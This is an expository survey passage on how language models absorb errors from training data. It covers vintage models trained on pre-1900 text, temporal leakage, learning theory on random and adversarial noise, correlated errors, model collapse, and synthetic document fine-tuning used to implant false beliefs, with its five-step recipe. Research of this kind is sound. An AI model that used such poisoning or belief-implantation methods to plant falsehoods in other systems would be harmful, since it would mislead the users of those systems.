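The independent researcher Michael Hla tested whether a model trained on older science could explain observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model whose base version was trained on 22 billion tokens, nearly all from before 1900. One of the observations Hla described to it was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper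 report based on a feature in Nature, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics prose without a working explanation.

Hla reports that the model favoured classical concepts and that further training on physics texts strengthened this tendency. Training a model to predict text should have this effect, since physics texts of the 1890s use classical physics. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a beam of light crossing an accelerating lift, and it explained the beam's behaviour by the ether. A physicist of 1900 might well have said the same, and the observations available then did not rule out every version of the ether, so this false answer isn't good evidence that the model reasoned badly.

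De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, studied an older belief, that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. The first experiment used a very small model of 110 million parameters. The model learned English from books with the astronomy removed, and De Bernardis then fine-tuned it on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors from before Copernicus. It completed each of 112 sentence openings 15 times before the fine-tuning and 15 times after, and a modern AI model classified the completions.

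After fine-tuning, statements that the Earth is at the centre fell from 3.3 to 1.9 percent, although one would expect them to increase. Completions about astronomy that took no clear position rose from 41 to 55 percent, and phrases such as "it would seem" became more common. The model had picked up the cautious style of medieval scholars but not a settled cosmology. It also sometimes asserted that the Earth moves, but this is weak evidence of a discovery. Completions mentioned a moving Earth more often before the model was trained on the old astronomers (8.3 percent) than afterwards (5.7 percent), and nearly all its output was only partly coherent. Some modern remarks may also have escaped the filter, and Ptolemy and Aristotle themselves discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it.

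In the second experiment, De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on modern astronomy, on the same old texts. The share of completions that explained the sky with celestial spheres, epicycles and other old machinery rose from about a third to about two thirds. The share of all completions that put the Earth at the centre rose from 8 to 16 percent, but among those with old machinery it stayed at about 24 percent. De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed the style of explanation, and that the change in stated cosmology followed from it.

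This is right about the geocentric statements but understates the drop in modern ones. Statements that the Earth moves or that the planets circle the Sun fell from 21 percent of completions to 3 percent. Even among completions in the old style, they fell from 13 percent to 2 percent. So the fine-tuned model mostly stopped asserting the modern view, usually without asserting the old one in its place. It may have retained the knowledge, since all the sentence openings imitated old prose and a model that keeps to the style of its prompt may leave out the modern view. Similarly, the models playing historical figures stayed in character while their internal representation of the facts hardly changed.

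### Later knowledge in old corpora

A vintage model is a fair test only if its corpus contains no later knowledge. Researchers call such contamination temporal leakage and have not yet been able to prevent it completely. For example, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

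Modern text can get into a collection of old books in several ways. A reprint may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that had begun before 1913. The catalogue dated each volume by the year its series started, so later volumes passed the date filter. Scanning can also add modern facts. Levine and colleagues avoided the most accurate text-recognition systems because these are themselves AI models and sometimes insert what they have learned about the present.

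Even small amounts of leakage can seriously weaken claims of discovery. Hla's model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and presents a separate version trained without it. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes extra training on physics texts up to 1905. By then Max Planck had introduced energy quanta, and J. J. Thomson had suggested in 1903 that the energy of light is concentrated in separate spots. A model trained on such texts could propose that light comes in separate pulses by repeating Thomson.

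Leakage is also difficult to measure. Luo and colleagues questioned several vintage models about historical events and found that they could describe at most 0.9 percent of those after their cutoffs, or 0.1 percent if the answer also had to include the right year. These figures are low partly because the models have poor recall. With the year required, Talkie got only 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff right, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2 percent. Models with such poor recall would also fail to describe most of the later events that had leaked into their training data.

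The other common check is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year. For Talkie, this probability falls after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, as it should. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that such a drop doesn't prove that a corpus ends where it should. The probability also fell for later events in a model whose training data contained the history book used for the test.

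Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers during reinforcement learning. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But after this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles, the numbered lists of internet articles.

A modern judge would do more damage in a test of discovery. If a judge trained on quantum theory gave slightly higher marks to answers closer to that theory, the marks would guide the model to the right answer over thousands of rounds, and the test wouldn't show that the model could make the discovery on its own. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such influence by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in old source passages, though modern models still helped to select the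 examples.

The choice of questions also gives the model hints. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, another of Hla's model cards, describes training in which the model sees evidence for the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics cannot explain it. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained measurements, and nobody told them which ones would overturn their theory. The lift is an even stronger hint, because part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that a lift had anything to do with gravity.

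### Why the results are weak

No vintage model has yet corrected a major false belief of its era. The false beliefs may be the cause, but there are several other possible causes, and the experiments do little to separate them.

Model size is an obvious explanation, since the vintage models in the table above improve as they get larger. But their corpora also grow, from 22 billion tokens for GPT-1900 to 260 billion for Talkie, so the comparison can't show which of the two helps. Size and data quantity also can't explain everything, because GPT-2 XL beats TypewriterLM on the modern wording with about a fifth of the parameters and a smaller corpus, some 40 gigabytes of web text.

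The quality of the text has a large effect on how well these models learn. Everything printed before 1931 has to go through optical character recognition, which turns pictures of pages into text, often with many mistakes. To measure the effect, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old works. With the same amount of computation, the raw output of conventional software gave only 30 percent of the learning efficiency of human transcription. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Transcription errors can therefore make a vintage model learn much less efficiently, whatever opinions the old texts contain. Levine and colleagues suspect that these errors and a different mix of subjects account for the rest of the gap between Talkie and its modern twin.

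Missing experiments are another cause, but researchers can partly make up for them. Hla did so by describing the decisive observations in the prompt. A fuller version of the 1911 test would let the system request any measurement that was possible at the time, and human assistants would supply the results.

Finally, a model can miss a simple law even when all its data are true. Zhang describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. If a model can fail this way on perfect data, Hla's results don't show how much of GPT-1900's failure was due to nineteenth-century physics. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained on equally messy text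 with the false theories corrected, and a problem new to both models.

Larger vintage models would help, but there may not be enough old text to train very large ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than the systems that now prove famous theorems. The shortage is worse for earlier cutoffs, because less text survives from the periods when science was most mistaken. De Bernardis's small model learned from only about 30 million tokens, and even then the general part of its corpus had to include fairly recent books.

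## How much error a learner can absorb

Experiments with vintage models can't isolate the harm done by false beliefs, because old corpora are also small and badly transcribed. Mathematicians have studied simpler learning problems in which they choose how much of the data is wrong and in what way. In these problems, the pattern of the errors matters far more than their number. A learner can find the truth when 40 percent of its examples are wrong at random, but an adversary who controls 1 percent of the examples can leave it permanently unsure about something.

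### Random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a new customs official who wants to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, records who was smuggling, and looks for a rule based on visible traits such as hairstyle or nervousness. Some records are wrong, because a search can miss a hidden package and a smuggler can slip contraband into someone else's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each record has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others, and that η is below one half.

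The official can't look for a rule that fits every record, since even the true rule will disagree with some of them. Angluin and Laird's solution is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Suppose a rule misjudges a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, which happens in a share

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

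of cases. For the true rule d is 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the records, and every other rule that misjudges some travellers disagrees with more. A rule that misjudges a fraction ε does worse than the true rule by ε(1 − 2η).

The official needs enough records for this gap to stand out from chance variation. Halving a gap quadruples the number of records needed to detect it, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². If there are N candidate rules and the official wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

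m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

records. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be right about 80 percent of travellers and to be 98 percent sure of achieving this, so ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives about 576 records when none are wrong and about 14,400 when 40 percent are wrong, which is 25 times as many. At 49 percent it gives 1.4 million. But noise sets no ceiling on accuracy, because the official can reach any smaller ε by collecting more records. Only at exactly 50 percent do the records become useless, since they are then no better than coin flips.

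The formula covers the number of records but not computing time, and Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest records can be intractable. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), later work adapted many efficient learning algorithms to tolerate random noise. The limit of one half applies only to yes-or-no questions. If a question has many possible answers, the truth can still be the most common answer even when most sources are wrong.

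### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) assumed that each training example has probability β of coming from an adversary who knows the true rule and can write anything, including entirely invented examples. They proved that for all but trivial learning problems, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), because the adversary can make two hypotheses produce identical data.

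Suppose β is 1 percent and one traveller in 99 arrives on the night ferry. Consider two possible worlds that differ only in whether all the ferry passengers are smugglers or none are. Out of 10,000 records, about 9,900 are genuine, and about 100 of these concern ferry passengers. The colleague forges another 100 records of ferry passengers, labelling them innocent if the real ones are smugglers and smugglers if the real ones are innocent. Either way, the official ends up with about 100 records of each kind and can only guess whether ferry passengers are smugglers. A wrong guess misjudges one traveller in 99, or about 1.01 percent, which is 0.01/0.99. Ten million records would not help, because they would contain about 100,000 of each kind.

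Kearns and Li give the rule of thumb that 90 percent accuracy requires less than about 10 percent malicious error. They also show that, with enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error below ε as long as the malicious error rate β is less than ε/4, so an adversary who controls 1 percent of the examples can't push the error much above 4 percent. Learning close to the theoretical limit on β takes many more examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if β falls short of the limit by Δ, the number needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ².

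An average error of 1 percent can sound harmless, but the adversary decides where it falls. The official judges almost everybody correctly and knows nothing about the ferry. Similarly, a language model could do very well on average and still be wrong about everything concerning one person or product. (Poisoning experiments have measured how few documents this can take.)

Consistent errors, like those from the stretched tape, can have the same effect without an adversary. If all inspectors overlook the same hiding place, Angluin and Laird's formula doesn't apply, because the errors aren't independent.

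### Copies

Documents often copy one another, so a corpus has fewer independent sources than it seems to. If 101 independent sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. That falls to 60 percent if 100 of the sources copied the other one. The copies may even look more convincing because they all agree, while independent sources would typically split about 61 to 40.

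Most real cases lie somewhere in between. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives what happens when the voters, in its case language models, are partly correlated. If each is right with probability α, and an underlying correlation ρ links their errors, then the majority's error falls as voters are added, but only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For sources that are right 60 percent of the time, a correlation of only 0.1 sets this floor at 21 percent, however many sources there are. With perfect correlation it is 40 percent, the same as for a single source.

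Official texts are an extreme case, because people copy them word for word. When the European Union finds a mistake in a law, it publishes the correction separately, and many copies of the law never incorporate it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 2,082 such corrections against a legal dataset used for training and found that 95.5 percent of the passages still had the mistake. Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious mistakes of this kind, without giving them the documents. When an answer committed to one version, it was the mistaken one 45 percent of the time, and only one of the 295 answers was an admission of not knowing. The models did better than the dataset alone would suggest, perhaps because they were also trained on corrected copies or could infer which version made more sense.

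### Right and wrong answers in one corpus

The theorems are about learners that choose a single rule, whereas a language model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Krestnikov tested whether the contrast between scattered and consistent errors also holds for language models. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A program made scattered errors by putting a plausible mistake into a step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. It made consistent errors by applying one false rule to every problem of a type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

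The obvious test is to check whether the trained model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this test is biased. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, about the average here, and the model simply reproduces the fact that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives 50 percent to the correct solution and about 4 percent to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model doesn't favour correct solutions as a group. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the program could have produced:

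share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

In this example, the baseline share is exactly 50 percent. A higher share means the model favours correct solutions beyond their frequency in the corpus.

Against scattered errors, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, and 59.4 percent on a separately generated corpus, which is a modest advantage. The biased test would have made it look much larger, because the same models ranked the correct solution above the wrong one from the corpus 87 percent of the time. Against one consistent false rule, they gave the correct solution 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave it 54 to 57 percent against scattered errors on new problems and about half against the consistent rule.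 In these main tests, no model of any size filtered out a consistent false rule.

The difference grew when Krestnikov changed how often the errors appeared. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the model still chose the correct solution 36 percent of the time, well above the new baseline of 20 percent. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the model preferred whichever version was more common. It preferred the false rule in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed it, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did.

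A likely explanation is that a model can predict correct solutions by learning arithmetic but has to memorize random mistakes one by one. Krestnikov tested this by letting the last digit of a number in the problem determine the mistake, which gave the model a learnable pattern. The correct share fell to between 43 and 45 percent in the larger models. When the pattern was too complicated to learn, the share stayed between 53 and 56 percent. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The correct solution still received about two thirds of the probability when compared only with the mistake the pattern picked out, and the lower share could partly reflect less confidence in arithmetic generally.

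The one exception among the consistent rules added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the later steps correct. The correct solution scored 55.6 percent against this rule in the model with 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent in the one with 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so we don't know which consistent rules will fail to displace the correct solution.

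Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* originally argued that models favour the truth because true systems have shorter descriptions than false ones. The main evidence was that adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's win rate in paired comparisons from 47 to 79 percent. But the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at 48 percent, so the second rule had only split the wrong solutions' probability between two forms. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth depends on the length of the false system's description, that models favour consistent errors over the truth, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters scored below the baseline on the main corpus even against scattered errors, partly because they gave a lot of probability to mistakes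 that never occurred in the corpus.

The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from simple mathematics. (Krestnikov also replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the originals.) A more capable model could easily find that a(b + c) = ab + c is false by substituting numbers, since 2(3 + 4) is 14 while 2 × 3 + 4 is 10. But, as with the capital of Australia, working out the truth wouldn't help it predict the corpus.

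### How a learner can surpass its sources

An answer can be the most likely one even if its probability is small. A model that always gives its most likely answer can therefore be right far more often than the people who wrote its corpus.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, giving them only lists of moves and never the rules. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data.

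The improvement came from using a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely moves. At temperature τ, the software raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the best move 40 percent and six weaker moves 10 percent each. The software plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 percent at 0.5, and almost 100 percent near zero. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the corpus. If weak players usually see the best move but each blunders in a different way, the best move is still the most common, so the software almost always plays it.

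Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't surpass the best player it learned from if every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. The model then plays like a random mixture of those players, which on average does no better than the best of them. In the experiments, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Those positions may account for most of the improvement in rating.

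A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes are less varied, and they found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. However, all three models ended up near 1500, so this might also have been the limit of what such a small model could learn from lists of moves. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

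When a question has many possible answers, a learner can tolerate much less accurate sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on statements by 100 simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

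This doesn't work if the 80 share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues point out that the right answer can still be the most common one if people write more about subjects they know. Suppose 5 percent of people know the right answer and the rest repeat the same myth. If those who know write 30 times as much about the subject, the right answer appears in 150 documents for every 95 with the myth. If they write only 10 times as much, it appears in 50 for every 95. In an experiment on this principle, simulated experts who knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but wrote mostly about those, could produce a nearly perfect model when there were enough of them. But the experts' errors again appear to have been random, so the experiment didn't directly test a shared myth.

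Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine facts that no single expert knew together, such as who someone's employer is and where that employer comes from. The experts made no errors in this test. The model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, and more than 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing strategy got 20 percent. So a model can reach conclusions that none of its sources could have reached alone. The same ability would let it draw further false conclusions from a false fact.

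### When averaging fails

The common practice of taking the majority answer from several AI models helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they often don't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the paper concludes from this that the group "knows" the answers. That is doubtful, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 99 percent of four-option questions.

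When models vote on an answer, several from the same family can outvote a better one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5 percent of the questions in one test, the best model was right and the majority was wrong, which the paper attributes to errors shared within families. Voting was still more accurate overall than the best model, at 86.7 percent against 86.3 percent.

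*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. The link with accuracy would make sense if improvement first removes isolated mistakes and leaves the misconceptions that many documents share. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if they had learned from separate corpora.

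### Errors that models pass on

Models now write much of the text that later models will learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of the pages in a large public collection of web text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent on the best-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sites will collect less AI-written text.

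Text produced with AI isn't necessarily false, and in some cases the AI may only have corrected the grammar. But pages written by one model are less independent than pages written by different people. If the model gives the wrong birth date for a medieval monk, hundreds of websites can publish the same date, and a later model will be trained on what looks like hundreds of independent sources.

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made it famous with a 2024 article in *Nature*. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Shumailov's team fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text from the one before. Later models began to write things the original would never have written, "misperceiving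 reality based on errors introduced by their ancestors".

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that each generation's data replace all earlier data. The earlier table example, in which the average of 100 people's measurements was off by about 1 centimetre, shows how much this matters. Suppose a model produces 100 artificial measurements, scattered around that average by 10 centimetres like the real ones, and the next model learns only from these. If this repeats, each generation adds a new random error of about 1 centimetre, and after 100 generations the estimate will typically be off by √100, or 10, centimetres.

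If the artificial measurements are instead added to all the earlier ones, generation t contributes only a fraction 1/t of the data, and its error shrinks accordingly. After 100 generations, the typical error is

√(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100²) ≈ 1.28 centimetres,

and it will stay below 1.29 centimetres however long the process continues. This is so even though 99 percent of the measurements are artificial by then. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, experiments and proofs by several groups likewise found that errors grow without limit when data are replaced but not when they accumulate.

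Accumulation keeps the estimate from drifting away, but it doesn't correct the original error. The 9,900 artificial measurements make the estimate slightly worse than it was with the first 100 people alone, while 9,900 more real ones would have cut the error to about 0.1 centimetres. If the first 100 people all used a stretched tape, every later generation would contain the same error.

Other work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving with more data when as little as 0.1 percent of its training data is synthetic, meaning generated by a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and possible even when its share is small. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that collapse is inevitable with only synthetic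 data, but estimates how much can be mixed with real data while still avoiding collapse.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any loss compared with real data as collapse, while others require errors to grow without limit. Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The 0.1 percent result also matters less if improvement stops only once the error is very small. If 0.1 percent of the table measurements came from a source that was off by 1 centimetre, the average would stop improving at an error of a hundredth of a millimetre. No comparable figure is available for a large language model, so the practical importance of the result is unclear.

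A model can avoid collapse even when it trains only on another model's output, provided that the other model learns from stable sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves this for networks of models that learn from each other. In these networks, direct or indirect contamination from models without such sources causes collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues do expect one kind of damage, the loss of rare material. A model tends to produce common things more often than rare ones, so each generation's text can under-represent unusual facts and views. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes related work that predicts that the range of ideas will keep narrowing, and proposes a greater variety of models as a remedy.

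AI-written errors can most easily become the majority view when they concern rare facts. Thousands of people have written independently about the capital of Australia, so a few hundred wrong pages would hardly change the balance. But only two or three scholars may have written about an obscure medieval monk. Models are especially likely to invent details about such subjects, and 20 pages repeating an invented birth date would outnumber the scholars' accounts even if every old document stayed in the corpus.

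## Repeating a false claim, believing it and acting on it

A model trained on 20 web pages that give the wrong birth date for a medieval monk may well repeat the date when asked. It might also conclude from the date that the monk was too young to have written a certain chronicle, and defend the date to a user who objects. Researchers study this by deliberately training a model on a false claim, then testing whether the model only repeats the claim or also reasons from it and defends it.

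### How researchers implant a claim

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
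2. A language model condenses the description into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as recipes or news articles, and plans specific documents of each kind.
4. It writes several documents for each plan, then revises them to make them more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers fine-tune an existing model on about 40,000 of these documents, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

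The result is consistent error in a very pure form, since every document takes the claim for granted and none contradicts the others.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across a wide range of contexts. The boldest false claims they trained into models did not fully meet this standard. For example, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model then used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the correct one.

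### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a fuller set of tests for what they call belief depth. They checked whether a model uses a false claim in related reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it in its activations as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. From most to least plausible, these were invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries; false events from before that date; technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane; and claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the cube law of gravity.

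Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic document fine-tuning with two methods that need less computation. One is prompting, which puts the claim in the model's instructions. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes selected parameters so that the model links a subject such as cake baking to a new object such as 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would use a claim by giving them tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it. For the cake claim, these included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both prompting and fine-tuning led the models to apply most of the claims in these tasks, but direct editing mostly failed. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, because a story with many parts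 doesn't break down neatly into subject-object pairs.

Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false claim either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while fine-tuned models kept to most claims other than the least plausible ones and often tried to convince the second model that it was wrong.

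These experiments test the self-correction argument almost directly, and the results count against it. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to its belief in the claims. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning at most 10 percent of the time, and with the more plausible claims it usually switched to the false one. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with size.

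However, 1,200 tokens is little by current standards, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that existing training gives models no particular reason to question what they have learned. The models also had only their own memory to rely on. Looking up a recipe would probably have helped them more than thinking longer, just as the reader of the forged Wichita corpus learned more from one sundial reading than from a billion documents.

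For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues first used truth probes trained on general knowledge. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, and the facts those claims replaced as false, whether the models had been prompted or fine-tuned. Since prompted models often abandoned the same claims under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The model may not have disbelieved even the claims that the probe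 caught. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

### Why the boldest claims stay brittle

Before the fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model gave to the false version of each claim. This probability was a good predictor of the fine-tuning's success, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

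A bold false claim might be harder to implant because it conflicts with more of the pretraining corpus. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, with the Sun pulling on each kilogram of a planet with a force of k/r³, a planet in a circular orbit would move at speed √k/r. Its year would last 2πr²/√k, which grows with the square of its distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 2.3 Earth years instead of the actual 1.88. The corpus contains the real figure many times, along with many other facts that fit only the inverse-square law. By contrast, a false report that a golfer turned down a contract conflicts with only a few news stories.

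So a bold claim does produce the clash that the self-correction argument depends on. But the fine-tuned Haiku acted on the clash only when the question drew its attention to the two laws, and it used the false law when solving problems. Training on more documents also strengthened the boldest claims, so their brittleness depends partly on the number of documents.

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents affect whether a model believes their claims. Models typically came to believe the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The apparent credibility of the sources mattered little, since replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing every name and affiliation, hardly changed the results. If this also holds in pretraining, the usual signs of a reliable source may help a model less than one would hope.

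When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the same number of documents but with less variety, it repeated the claim about as often when asked directly but used it much less in other reasoning. A falsehood that appears in recipes, textbooks and news reports may therefore affect a model's reasoning more than one sentence copied the same number of times.

### What happens to the rest of the model's knowledge

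An experiment on two small Llama 3 models used truth probes to measure how far an implanted claim spreads to related statements. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the probe's score for the cake claim rose by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for statements that the claim makes more likely rose by 0.27. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the score for the claim rose by 0.38, while the score for the related statements hardly changed. A stranger claim, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, spread to related statements in both models. Each group had only 20 statements, so the difference between the two models is only suggestive.

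The probe also became worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods unrelated to the claim. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted claim. Fine-tuning on a set of mathematical reasoning problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75, so the drop may come from training on unusual text, whether or not it is false, rather than from false claims damaging the model's general ability to tell true from false.

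Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found clearer damage to models' ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false claim scored lower than before. A model trained on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim stated in the prompt before its document, kept most of this ability. Results on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed in either case, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

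Views, like facts, can spread beyond the topics a model was trained on. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations changed its answers less the further the questions were from the training topics, but still affected its behaviour on a test of gender bias.

All these experiments add one false story to a finished model. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied continued pretraining, in which developers update a model with newly collected text that may contain both true and false versions of a fact. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-established facts, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. They varied the share of passages that gave a wrong answer, such as Marseille as the capital of France.

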